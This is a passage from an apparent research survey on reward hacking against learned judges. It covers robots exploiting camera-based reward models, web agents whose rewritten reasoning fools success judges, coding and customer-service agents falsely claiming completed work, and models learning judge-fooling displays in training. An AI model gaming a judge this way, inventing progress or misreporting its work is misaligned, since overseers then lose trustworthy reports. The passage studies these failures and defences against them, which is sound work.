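The check also depends on someone knowing what to look for. A failure that nobody has thought to label stays among the "other failures", where it can be obscured by many low scores, as happened with the wrong drawer in the overall AUROC. If the starting policy never produces a behaviour, there is no score to compare.

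### Putting the other objects back

When the check predicts trouble, training more gently only slows the increase. Luo and colleagues also tried subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for "open the middle drawer". This resembles a judge that compares two possible goals, and it should favour the right drawer if the model's scores distinguish the two goals. Robometer's scores did not, with an average difference of −0.07 for successes and +0.02 for wrong-object failures, so the subtraction made the ranking worse.

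Their repair alters the frames that Robometer scores. After an attempt, the simulator restores the scene at each of the eight frames and returns every object that the instruction doesn't name to its starting position, leaving the robot and the named object where they were. The simulator then renders the altered scenes, and Robometer scores them with the original instruction. If the robot pulled out the upper drawer, the new frames show it in front of a cabinet where nothing has moved.

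This reduced the average score of wrong-object failures in the drawer task from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27, while the average score of successes fell only from 0.64 to 0.61. The check predicted no increase, and training confirmed this. Success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, almost the same as with true completion. In the cube placement where the robot had learned to stack the decoy under Robometer, all three runs ended with no decoy stacks, and success rose from 19% to 82%.

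On the real arm, policies trained in simulation with the repaired reward opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of 120 trials and succeeded in 18.3%. Luo and colleagues ran these trials after the others, so differences between the two sessions could have affected the comparison.

Rendering the frames again without moving anything back did not help, which shows that the reset was responsible for the improvement. A simpler rule gave no reward if any unnamed object moved more than a millimetre. It failed because 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes in the drawer task had also nudged another drawer at least that far. Training on the rule reduced successes from 88 to 25 out of 512.

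The repair needs no outcome labels, but it needs a list of the objects each instruction names and a simulator that can restore past states. It also hides damage to other objects from the judge. A robot that opens both drawers gets full credit for the middle one. The share of attempts in which the upper drawer opened by more than 20 millimetres still rose by 4.7 points, about as much as under true completion. In the kitchen, the judge would see the mug in the sink and the plates back on the table, even if the robot had swept the plates onto the floor to reach the mug.

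## Web agents whose written reasoning changes the verdict

The drawer robot could influence its reward only through what appeared on camera. An agent built on a language model also writes a few sentences of reasoning before each action, and its judge often reads them along with the screenshots. If the judge believes the reasoning, the agent can earn a good verdict by describing success. In January 2026, *Gaming the Judge* measured how much such descriptions change the verdicts of success judges, which decide whether a web agent has completed its task.

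### Same actions, different words

The researchers had a language model rewrite the agent's reasoning in finished attempts, leaving every action and screenshot unchanged. A failed attempt was still a failure, so any change in the verdict came from the rewritten reasoning.

The collection held 800 attempts at 659 tasks, such as booking a hotel, shopping or filling in a form. Nine models judged the attempts, ranging from small open-weight models to GPT-4o, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. Each judge saw the task, the agent's actions and reasoning, and the screenshots, then answered "success" or "failure".

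Besides the false-positive rate, the study reports a *verdict-flip rate*, the share of attempts that the judge first rejected but accepts after the rewrite.

Two of the five rewriting strategies changed only the style: one made the agent sound confident and the other made it sound careful. The other three added false content. They claimed progress that had not happened, blamed the website for problems that did not exist, or redefined the task so that the agent's actions seemed to fit it. Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote each attempt once per strategy, using at each step only what had happened up to then. Nobody tuned the wording to a particular judge.

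### How much invented progress helped

Invented claims of progress had the largest average effect. They raised the false-positive rate by 20 to 30 percentage points for GPT-4o and for GLM-4.1V, a small open-weight model. GPT-4o accepted 29.2% of the failed attempts with their original reasoning and more than half with the invented claims, a rise of 27.3 points. Its verdict-flip rate was higher, at 41.8%, because that measure counts only the failures that GPT-4o had first rejected. The paper's headline figure of "up to 90%" is a relative increase, meaning that the rate almost doubled.

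A more confident tone alone typically added 5 to 10 points, and a more careful tone had less effect. Some judges were harder to mislead. When the rewritten reasoning blamed the website, Claude Sonnet 4's rate rose by 7.8 points, from 15.6%.

A judge's accuracy on ordinary attempts did not predict how well it resisted invented claims of progress. GLM-4.1V and Claude Sonnet 4 had nearly identical F1 scores, which combine how many successes a judge finds with how often its "success" verdicts are right. Yet the invented claims raised GLM-4.1V's false-positive rate by at least 20 points and Claude Sonnet 4's by about 7.5.

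Difficulty in reading screenshots explains only part of the effect. When the researchers replaced the screenshots with written descriptions, invented claims of progress still raised GPT-4o's false-positive rate by 17.5 points.

In many of the changed verdicts the researchers examined, the judge accepted a claim that the recorded actions contradicted. In others, it began giving credit for effort. One agent had to identify a hotel but submitted a contact form instead, and the judge treated this as a reasonable workaround once the reasoning included a claim that the website was at fault.

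A success judge that makes that last mistake is acting much like a goal judge, which can properly use effort and stated intentions as evidence. In the booking example from the first section, the agent clicked 31 March instead of 30 March, but its original reasoning already said that it needed to select 30 March. A goal judge could have correctly inferred the instructed goal from that sentence and rewarded the failed attempt, even if nobody had rewritten the agent's reasoning.

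GPT-5 labelled 500 of the attempts behind these results, and the other 300 labels came from an existing benchmark. One person checked GPT-5 on 50 tasks and agreed with it every time, but other models' scores in the same check imply that only two or four of those 50 attempts were successes. The check therefore provides little evidence of how often GPT-5 labels a success as a failure. Any such errors would make some correct verdicts count as false positives.

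### What a false claim would be worth

The error rates show what invented progress could earn if the verdict were a reward. Suppose an agent completes 40% of its tasks and gets 1 point whenever the judge accepts an attempt. With its original reasoning, GPT-4o accepted 91.6% of real successes and 29.2% of failures, so at those rates the agent would average

0.40 × 0.916 + 0.60 × 0.292 = 0.54

If the agent described invented progress in its failed attempts, GPT-4o would accept about 56.5% of them and the average would rise to 0.71. Without doing this, the agent would have to raise its task completion rate by 26 points, to about 66%, to earn as much.

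### Two agents with different tones

A separate trial with 50 web tasks compared two live agents built on GPT-5-mini. The researchers told one to report problems plainly and the other to sound confident and treat problems as minor. Both completed nearly the same share of tasks, but the judges overestimated the confident agent's success rate, GLM-4.1V by 19.6 points and GPT-4o by 22.9 points.

Tone doesn't explain all of that excess, because these judges also accept many failures described in ordinary language. If an agent succeeded half the time, GPT-4o would overrate it by about 10 points at the error rates above. But both judges rated the confident agent substantially higher than the plain one. The main experiment held the actions fixed because an instruction about tone can change what an agent does as well as what it writes.

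In both experiments, people introduced the misleading narration by editing the reasoning or instructing the agent, so neither shows that an agent would learn to write this way in training. The rewrites could overstate the danger if training rarely produces such claims, or understate it if agents learn wording in training that is especially persuasive to a particular judge.

### Stricter judges miss more successes

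In the simplest defence, the researchers warned the judge that the agent's reasoning might be wrong or misleading and told it to rely on the actions and screenshots. The table shows the effect on invented progress, in percentage points.

| Judge | Failures accepted, original reasoning | Increase with invented progress | Increase with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 6.4% | 7.5 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 15.6% | 7.5 | 3 |
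| GPT-4o | 29.2% | 27 | 18 |
| Pixtral-12B | 41.9% | 36 | 32 |

Giving the judge a checklist of requirements helped less consistently. More computation helped a little. Taking a majority vote over 32 verdicts instead of 4 reduced the relative increase in GPT-4o's false-positive rate from 93% to 84%.

These defences also made judges reject more real successes. Strong warnings or removing the reasoning cut the verdict-flip rate by up to 30 to 40% in relative terms, but recall, the share of real successes that the judge accepts, fell by 10 to 20 points. In a separate test on unedited attempts, removing the reasoning lowered o4-mini's recall by about 13 points, while precision, the share of "success" verdicts that are right, barely improved. The researchers conclude that the defences mostly made judges stricter and did not make them better at telling real progress from false claims.

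### Newer judges and unedited claims

All nine judges date from 2024 or 2025. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, tested a newer model, GPT-5.2, on unedited attempts by web agents. They first substituted it for GPT-4o in an existing judging method that uses the screenshots and the agent's final answer. They then used it in their own method, which checks each requirement against the most relevant screenshots and gives these precedence over the agent's claims. The table covers 140 attempts that people labelled.

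| Judge | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, existing method | 76% | 45% | 31 points |
| GPT-5.2, existing method | 56% | 10% | 46 points |
| GPT-5.2, new method | 68% | 1% | 67 points |

The last column shows an agent's average gain from turning a failure into a success. The newer model was much stricter but separated successes from failures better. Changing the method improved the separation further and recovered some of the missed successes.

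A newer model can be a more lenient judge. *MM-tau-p²* (2026) compared GPT-5 with GPT-4.1 as judges of customer-service agents and found that GPT-5 gave pass rates up to 17 points higher. GPT-5 often counted handing the customer to a human as a success, on the grounds that the agent had tried everything it could. Some of these hand-offs were justified, but others should have counted as failures.

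False claims are also common when nobody edits the text. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a finding that in 68% of runs, coding agents skipped files they had been asked to review. In 80% of those runs, they claimed to have reviewed everything or did not disclose that they had skipped files.

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 1,730 failed attempts by customer-service agents. In 36% of them, the agent's last message claimed an action that the database did not show. Advani then asked five judge models to tell such false successes from real ones, using different parts of the record. These are the AUROC scores for two of the judges, where 0.5 is chance:

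| What the judge saw | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 0.576 | 0.488 |
| Without the agent's last message | 0.640 | 0.521 |
| User requests and tool outputs only | 0.605 | 0.545 |

In a comparison of only about 200 attempts, hiding the agent's words helped these two judges slightly but did not make them good at the task. Sonnet's 0.640 was the best result of any judge in any condition, including when judges had the full task specification. A simple classifier trained on word patterns reached about 0.83 on new tasks, so the records contained clues that the judges missed.

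Three of the judges also scored completion 0.27 to 0.36 higher when the agent made confident claims than when it admitted failure. This is partly reasonable, since an admission is good evidence of failure. But using these scores as a reward would encourage agents to hide their failures.

In a preliminary test, Advani rewrote admissions of failure as confident claims of completion, and about 20 to 25% of the judgments changed. Of these studies, this test comes closest to repeating the main experiment in *Gaming the Judge*, but none repeats it in full on a model released in 2026.

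### Judges that see only the final reply

Some developers give the judge only the user's request and the agent's last reply. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, showed that such a judge can seem to detect faults that its input doesn't show. Mohammadi calls it an "outcome-only" judge, but it was given the agent's account of the outcome, not the state of the database.

Mohammadi built a simulated support desk where a script handled every case correctly, then inserted a single fault into copies of these runs. In one fault type, the agent issued a refund without checking that the customer was eligible. The test set had 300 faulty runs and 100 correct ones. Four of the six fault types left the final reply unchanged.

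On those four types, a 14-billion-parameter model was given only the request and the reply, which were identical in each faulty run and its matching correct run. It flagged 34% to 76% of the faulty runs and the same share of the correct ones. Mohammadi subtracts one rate from the other to get *paired discrimination*, which was zero for all four types. The model was flagging certain ordinary replies, including 13 of the 17 that correctly reported a full-price refund.

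The same model flagged all 200 of these faulty runs and none of the 100 correct ones when it saw every step and was told to check each step. The instructions mattered too. When the model saw every step but had to judge only the reply, paired discrimination fell from 1.00 to 0.69.

The step-by-step judge had a different weakness, usually missing invented statements in the agent's reply. In 50 runs, the agent followed the procedure but added an invented promise or claim, using one of four wordings. The judge caught one wording in all 8 runs that used it, but caught the other three in only 1 of 42 runs. In 11 of its 41 misses, it mentioned the invented sentence and accepted it. A majority vote over three verdicts did not help, because they usually contained the same mistake.

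*Gaming the Judge* changed the agent's words and kept its actions fixed, while most of Mohammadi's faults did the opposite. A judge needs to pass both tests, and Mohammadi's step-by-step judge shows that a judge can be excellent at checking actions and still accept a false statement. The rates may not carry over to other settings, since the study used one simulated desk and two small models. When Mohammadi reran the reply-only judge on newer software in October, it flagged only 20% to 26% of faults of the same four types, again with zero paired discrimination.

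### Using the reasoning without trusting it

The main argument for showing judges an agent's reasoning is that its actions can be hard to interpret otherwise. A click on a numbered button may mean little until the agent explains what it was looking for. Honest reasoning can also reveal problems that the final screen doesn't show. Mohammadi cites Bowen Baker and colleagues (2025), who found that monitors reading a model's reasoning can far outperform monitors that see only its actions and outputs.

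The case for hiding the agent's written reasoning from the judge is strongest when the verdict serves as a reward. Training then reinforces any wording that makes the verdict more favorable, so the reasoning becomes less reliable as evidence just when the judge's mistakes matter most. This is less of a concern in a one-off evaluation, where the agent has had no chance to adapt its wording to the judge.

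Removing other parts of the record along with the reasoning would make verdicts less reliable. In *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026) replaced parts of agents' records with summaries or hid the work of helper agents. Across seven judge models, including Gemini 3.7 Flash, up to 31% of previously correct verdicts became wrong or unusable. Restoring the missing material recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts. They hid actions and observations, so their figures don't measure the effect of hiding the reasoning alone.

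A judge can also check the agent's claims against other evidence. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), the judge received the agent's report and a measured list of the files whose contents had reached the agent, so it only had to compare the two.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, turned this into a general rule for agents that operate computers and phones. The judge may use the agent's reasoning and completion message to decide what to inspect, but it needs evidence such as a saved file, a database entry or a screenshot taken after the action to confirm that a requirement has been met.

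When both used the same Gemini 3 model, this method outperformed a judge that read the record once, and it rejected about 80% of false completion reports. On Android tasks, the false-positive rate fell from 15.4% to 7.7%, while the share of successes accepted rose from 70% to 88%. On desktop tasks, the false-positive rate fell from 27.9% to 13.9%, while the share of successes accepted fell only from 75% to 71%. This defence probably lost so few successes because inspecting the machine gives the judge new evidence, which a warning to distrust the agent does not.

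The method depends on access to the machine after the attempt. When only a record of the attempt remains and the evidence is inconclusive, Sun and colleagues use a verdict from a single reading of that record. They needed to do this for 23% of the recorded web tasks. The record can include the agent's reasoning, so a false claim there could still decide the verdict in those cases.

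## Which displays a language model learns when a judge supplies the reward

In the main experiments on web agents, researchers added the false claims to the agents' reasoning. An agent can also discover a display during training, as one did in *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) while learning to carry out tasks on a simulated smartphone, such as finding out which city most of the user's friends live in. Its reward came from a success judge that compared every action that changed something on the phone with a reference action. A program compared the details that had to match exactly, and a language model compared free text. In search tasks, the only action the judge compared was the agent's final message to the user, so the reward depended largely on whether the language model accepted that message.

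The agent learned to fill the message with increasingly complex code-like text. The text gave the user no information, but it overwhelmed the language model judging it, which accepted it as a correct answer. Froger and colleagues then added the same check on message style to every task, which stopped the exploit. They don't report how often the agent used it or how many training steps it took to appear.

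### Exposure

A judge can have many weaknesses, and a model may never exploit most of them during training. In November 2026, Lyu and colleagues tested whether a developer can predict which weakness a model will exploit first. They trained a small language model (1.5 billion parameters) to solve mathematics problems. Its only reward came from a success judge, another language model that compared each answer with a reference solution.

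Their method, *group-normalized* reinforcement learning, has the model write eight answers to each problem, and the judge gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. The *advantage* of an answer is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If the judge accepts only one of the eight answers, that answer has an advantage of 2.47. If it accepts six, each of them has an advantage of 0.54. If it accepts all eight, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

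Training can reinforce a pattern only if the model produces it and the judge accepts it. *Exposure* is how often the model produces a pattern, multiplied by how often the judge wrongly accepts it. Lyu and colleagues also multiply by the number of responses per training step, which gives the number of rewards the pattern earns per step at the start of training. Their runs used 256 responses per step, eight for each of 32 problems.

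Suppose a model produces one pattern in 2% of its responses and the judge accepts it 60% of the time. The model produces another pattern in only 1% of its responses, but the judge accepts that one 90% of the time. Their exposures are

256 × 0.02 × 0.60 = 3.07

256 × 0.01 × 0.90 = 2.30

The model should exploit the more common pattern first, even though the judge is better at rejecting it. In the main runs, the step at which exploitation began was roughly 280 divided by the exposure. That would put the start around step 90 for the more common pattern and around step 120 for the rarer one.

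### Which pattern the model exploited first

Lyu and colleagues studied 14 kinds of text that earlier research had shown to fool judges. Only 19 of 174,760 responses from their original model fitted any of these patterns, which would give an exposure below 0.03 even if a judge accepted all 19. The researchers therefore *seeded* the patterns by fine-tuning the model on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with about a quarter replaced by examples of the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the training examples, and the researchers rotated these shares across three starting models.

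They then did 33 training runs with seeded models and three with unseeded ones, using seven judges. Each run lasted 300 steps. A program hidden from the model checked the answers, so the researchers knew which accepted answers were wrong. They counted a pattern as exploited once the share of wrong but accepted answers of that kind had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive tests.

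Exploitation arose in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, the first pattern to rise sharply had the highest exposure. It had the highest false-positive rate in only 6 of them and was the most common pattern in only 2.

Those 12 runs shared three starting models, so they are not 12 independent tests. In six further runs, each with its own starting model, Lyu and colleagues seeded just two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose each pair so that one pattern had the higher exposure but the other had either the higher false-positive rate or the higher frequency. The pattern with the higher exposure won in all six runs. In two of them, as in the invented example, a pattern that the judge accepted 61% of the time beat one that it accepted 90% of the time, because the model produced the first about four to six times as often.

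The three runs with unseeded models showed no exploitation within 300 steps. The study therefore predicts which pattern wins once a model produces several at a noticeable rate, but doesn't show that a model will start producing them. Other studies found exploitation without seeding. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports inflated rewards when models trained on mathematics with a language model as the judge. 300 steps may also be too few. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained unseeded models for up to 1,200 steps. With some judges, the models' scores climbed slowly until around step 700 to 1,000 and then rose sharply. The researchers found that one of these models had learned to mislead the judges.

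A model's starting habits can also change before exploitation begins. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a bonus to a quality judge's reward for one superficial feature at a time, such as self-praise or a particular word. In six of eight settings, the model learned to exploit the bonus, starting between steps 68 and 478. Exploitation started sooner when the feature had appeared about as often in good answers as in poor ones early in training. In the slowest case, the odds of self-praise were only about half as high in good answers as in poor ones, so rewarding good answers discouraged self-praise. The researchers suspect that in the other two settings the model produced the feature too rarely to discover the bonus.

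### Why the first exploit may not last

Exposure describes the model at the start of training, so it can't be used to predict what happens after most answers fit one pattern. If the judge accepts that pattern 60% of the time, the average reward for the problem is close to 0.6. As with the drawer robot, a behaviour becomes more common only if it scores above the current average. The pattern that the judge accepts 90% of the time can therefore become more common, provided the model still produces it.

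Lyu and colleagues saw this in three of the four runs in which the first winner had the lower false-positive rate. The other pattern began to rise sharply 10, 20 and 130 steps later and had replaced the winner by the end of the run. In the fourth run, the model had stopped producing the other pattern, so the first winner stayed.

Fixing one weakness in a judge may just lead the model to exploit another. In four repeat runs, the researchers used a rule to reject one pattern. In two of the runs, they blocked the pattern that had won before, which delayed exploitation by only 10 and 20 steps, and a different pattern then won. In the other two, they blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate, which did not change which pattern won.

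### Hard problems make displays more profitable

All of the exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the original model had solved in only one or two of eight tries. Lyu and colleagues compared 12 pairs of runs that differed only in whether the problems were hard or easy, with easy ones solved in five to seven of the eight. The model exploited a pattern on the hard problems in seven pairs and on the easy problems in none, even though some patterns had exposures as high as 9.4 on the easy problems.

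The judges accepted 14.7% of the pattern responses on both hard and easy problems. But early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted only 19% to 23% of all responses to hard problems, compared with 61% to 67% for easy ones. An accepted display therefore stood out more from its group on a hard problem, where its advantage was about 2.6 times as large. The invented pattern with 60% acceptance would have scored well above average on the hard problems and slightly below average on the easy ones, where honest attempts usually earned the reward. The two sets of problems also came from somewhat different sources, which could explain part of the contrast.

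Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, found a similar effect when the judge was a program instead of a language model. They asked models to find the rule that determines which trains go east, for instance that eastbound trains carry a red car. The program checked only whether the answer classified the given trains correctly, so a model could pass by listing the eastbound trains one by one. Together, the models tested used 40 of these shortcuts in the ten easier levels and 458 in the ten harder ones. GPT-5-mini used none at its lowest reasoning setting, 32 at the medium setting and 84 at the highest.

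These models were already trained, so the counts don't show how the habit arose. Helff and colleagues also trained two identical models. The one rewarded by the original program increasingly relied on shortcuts. For the other, the program renamed the trains before checking the answer, which made a list of names useless. That model used hardly any shortcuts.

### What a stronger judge prevents

Many tasks have no single correct answer, so developers give the judge a *rubric*, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models this way on medical and scientific questions. The judge decided separately whether an answer met each criterion, so it judged quality rather than goals. A panel of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, applied the same rubrics, but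 its grades were not used in training.

Every 25 steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the training judge now credited but had not credited at the previous check. They measured what share of these new credits all three panel members rejected, weighting each criterion by its importance.

| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with the panel before training | New credits the panel rejected |
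|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 83% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 76% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The model in these runs had 7 billion parameters. With 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, the share for GPT-4o-mini in medicine again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. On a separate medical benchmark, the 7-billion-parameter model trained against GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gains by step 450, while the one trained against GPT-OSS-120B kept improving.

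Training widened the difference between the judges. Before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about twice as many medical criteria as GPT-OSS-120B and almost four times as many scientific ones. During training, it gave about seven times as many wrong credits overall as GPT-OSS-120B. Yet both judges made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions. They credited a two-part criterion when the answer covered only one part, treated an implied point as stated, or accepted a related point in place of the right one.

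A better judge can't correct for what the rubric leaves out. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel of three models preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% penalized errors or unwanted content.

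GPT-OSS-120B did much worse in experiments by Liu and colleagues, who used its scores as the reference and trained smaller judges to reproduce them. Some of these judges gave a score directly, while others reasoned first. Every model trained with a direct judge ended up with high rewards from that judge and low scores from GPT-OSS-120B. Larger judges delayed this but didn't prevent it.

The judges that reasoned first only appeared to solve the problem. GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger reference judge, also gave high scores to the models they trained. But when the researchers read more than 100 answers from one of these models, they found that it consistently refused the request and added text that vouched for the refusal. This display misled both the training judge and GPT-OSS-120B, and rewording GPT-OSS-120B's instructions to target it didn't help. It also misled GPT-4.1, which preferred the model's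 creative writing to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. Agreement with a stronger judge is therefore weak evidence that a model has improved when the training judge learned from that stronger judge.

In the mathematics study too, a judge's accuracy on ordinary answers poorly predicted its resistance to exploitation. Of two related judges, the more accurate one allowed exploitation in all three runs on hard problems, while the less accurate one allowed it in only one. The most resistant judge was also the smallest, a half-billion-parameter model built specifically for checking answers. It accepted each pattern on at most 0.4% of problems. A much larger general model released in 2026 rejected nearly all the patterns but accepted one on 85% of problems.

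### Training against an exact measure of the truth

The panel and the reference judge are also models, so their errors could distort these results. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task in which a program can calculate the true score exactly. A set of access rules allows or blocks an action based on ten features, such as the tool involved and the intent behind the request. The model must explain a decision by naming the features that caused it. There are only 124,416 combinations of features, so the program can work out which features caused the decision. The true score is high if the explanation names those features and no others.

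The researchers trained models of about 4 billion parameters for 150 steps against the true score or a flawed version of it. The starting model had a true score of 0.731. Where the table gives two numbers, they come from two runs.

| What the reward measured | True score after training |
|---|---|
| The true score | 0.838, 0.905 |
| The true score, with a language model reading which features the explanation named | 0.865 |
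| The true score, with a 15% chance of misreading each feature | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Whether the explanation gave the right decision | 0.714 |
| Whether the named features were enough to determine the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |

The reward in the last row never falls when an explanation names an extra feature, so the models padded their explanations. One late example named eight features when only three mattered. In the first of the two runs, the flawed reward ended at 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667. This display needed no seeding, probably because the starting model already named five or six features on average.

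The reward for the right decision failed differently. Nearly every explanation already gave the right decision, so all the answers in a group usually earned the same reward. This made the advantages zero in 137 of 150 steps, and the model learned nothing from those steps.

The language-model judge did no measurable harm, but it was used in only one training run. It also only identified the features that an explanation named, and the program calculated the score from them. When Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the study with different software and two base models, the reward that encouraged padding again reduced the true score in all ten runs. The score fell by 0.02 to 0.10, compared with about 0.22 in the original experiment, and they could not explain the difference.

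### From single answers to long trajectories

Apart from the smartphone agent, these studies trained models on single answers, and even that agent's judge compared one message with a reference. In the mathematics study, a pattern was nearly the whole answer, so the researchers could measure its false-positive rate by showing the same text to the judge on 471 problems. In a long trajectory, a display may be one sentence or one screenshot among dozens of steps, and whether the judge accepts it may depend on all the other steps. Researchers then need complete attempts with known outcomes to measure how often the judge wrongly accepts a display.

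Judges of long trajectories do accept failures as successes, which is the kind of error that exposure depends on. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 success judges on 1,019 human-labelled attempts, some of them 100 steps long, by agents that operate computers and phones. Wrongly accepted failures outnumbered wrongly rejected successes by three to one. The most accurate judge, Claude Opus 4.8, accepted 11% of all failures and 30% of those in a set of especially misleading attempts. GPT-4o accepted 31% and 83%, respectively.

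These judges also relied heavily on text. Removing the agent's written reasoning and action descriptions changed 22.7% of verdicts, and removing the reasoning alone changed 11.6%. Showing the judge different screenshots changed only 5% to 7%, no more than running the same judge again. Failed attempts were usually longer than successful ones, and length itself made an attempt harder to judge. These figures come from fixed attempts, so an agent trained against one of the judges could raise that judge's error rate.

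Improving the judge reduces exposure directly. If agents kept producing displays at the same rate, the redesigned judge from Rosset and colleagues would cut exposure by the same factor as it cut false positives.

Exposure also depends on how often the policy produces a display, which may be much more often for agents than in the mathematics study. In that study, fewer than one in 9,000 natural responses fitted a pattern. Advani's customer-service agents ended more than a third of their failed attempts with a false claim, though nobody had trained them to do so. Training may therefore not need any seeding for false claims of completion.

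The protection that easy problems gave the mathematics model may not extend to agents either. That model chose between trying to solve the problem and writing a fake answer, so the fake answer had to earn more reward than the average attempt. An agent that has failed at step 40 can only choose how to report the failure. Suppose its average reward on a fairly easy task is 0.75, and the judge accepts 30% of false claims of success but never accepts an admission of failure. A false claim then earns, on average, 0.45 less than the agent's average reward, and an admission earns 0.75 less. Training discourages both, but it discourages admissions more, so false claims make up a growing share of the remaining failures. This could happen on easy tasks as well as hard ones, as long as the agent can tell that it has failed.

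*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) provides some direct evidence from tasks that require a series of tool calls. It compares two closely related models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on identical tasks. R1-Zero, which had additional reinforcement learning, exploited weaknesses in the evaluation far more often. The comparison links this kind of training to exploitation by agents, but doesn't test whether exposure predicts which weakness they exploit first.

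## How this differs from ordinary reward hacking

An exaggerated reach, a wrong drawer and a false claim of success can all raise the score a judge gives, but they arose in different ways. The table compares the main cases.

| Case | What the judge saw | Question | Judge during training | Display | Task still done? | How the display arose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legible robot motion | The path so far | Which goal? | Fixed formula | Exaggerated bend | Yes | Engineers designed it |
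| Robot hand | Short clips from one angle | Which attempt is better? | Kept learning from new comparisons | Hand in front of the object | No | Training produced it |
| Recognizable skills | States of the environment | Which skill? | Learned alongside the policy | Any distinctive behaviour | There was no task | Training produced it |
| Written directions | The path | How likely are these directions? | Fixed | None reported | – | – |
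| Drawers and cubes | Camera images | Mostly success | Fixed | Right action, wrong object | No | Present at the start; training increased it |
| Web agents | Screenshots, actions and reasoning | Success? | No training | False claims of progress | No | Researchers wrote it |
| Mathematics | Answer and reference solution | Correct? | Fixed | Text such as a lone "{" | No | Researchers seeded it; training increased it |

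No row in the table combines a judge that assesses the agent's goal, a task the agent could fail, and a display learned in training. Dragan and Srinivasa's planner considered only paths that reached the right object, and the agents with recognizable skills had no task. The closest match is the search agent that was rewarded according to a model's guess at the user's question. Training may have taught the agent to repeat the question, but nobody measured how often it did. The kitchen robot that holds out the mug until time runs out is hypothetical.

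### The case for calling it ordinary

Skalse and colleagues define when a proxy reward can lead training astray. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the average total reward of policy π under two reward functions. The two are *hackable*, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

If J₁ is the proxy and J₂ the true reward, switching from π to π′ raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point of true reward. If the robot always cleans a fixed set of rooms, a proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic and bedroom is unhackable. Rewarding only the attic makes the proxy hackable, because cleaning the attic then scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth more in true reward.

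The robot with the mug fits the definition. The judge gives the posing failure 0.95 and the efficient success 0.60, but on the real task the failure scores 0 and the success scores 1.

Even if the judge scored every failure below every success, a robot that fails more often could still earn a higher average score. Suppose the judge gave the exaggerated success 0.9, the efficient success 0.6 and the pose 0.3. A robot that succeeds with exaggeration in 80% of attempts and fails by posing in the other 20% would average 0.78, while a robot that always succeeds efficiently would average 0.6.

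Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this for finite environments and rewards that depend on the current state and action. When the agent can vary the probabilities of its actions continuously, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one gives all policies the same value. This still holds if we consider only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy.

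The proof is simplest for an agent that can choose at random between complete policies before it starts. Suppose two rewards never conflict and neither values all policies equally. Then some policy is best under both rewards, some policy is worst under both, and mixtures of these two cover every value in between. Under the first reward, any other policy π is worth as much as a mixture that chooses the best policy with probability α. Under the second reward, that probability is β. If α and β differed, a mixture with a probability between them would beat π under one reward and lose to it under the other, contradicting the assumption that the rewards never conflict. So α equals β for every policy, and the two rewards rank all policies identically. The argument also works for a judge that scores whole trajectories, provided each trajectory's score stays fixed.

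A goal-inference reward is therefore hackable, but so is almost any imperfect reward. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and stress that a hackable reward won't necessarily be hacked. They also list the robot hand among their examples of reward hacking.

The formula for KL-regularized optimization supports the same view, because it applies to any fixed score for a trajectory, whether a probability of success, a number of points or a posterior over goals.

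A model can also produce an answer that only looks right when its judge makes no inferences. In the train puzzles from Helff and colleagues, a program checked the answers, yet GPT-5 sometimes wrote its list of eastbound trains as a general rule, with a condition naming individual cars. Helff and colleagues suggest that training may have encouraged models to conceal such shortcuts. But their checking program can't be why GPT-5 disguised the list, because the program also accepts a plain list.

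### People also change their behaviour for an observer

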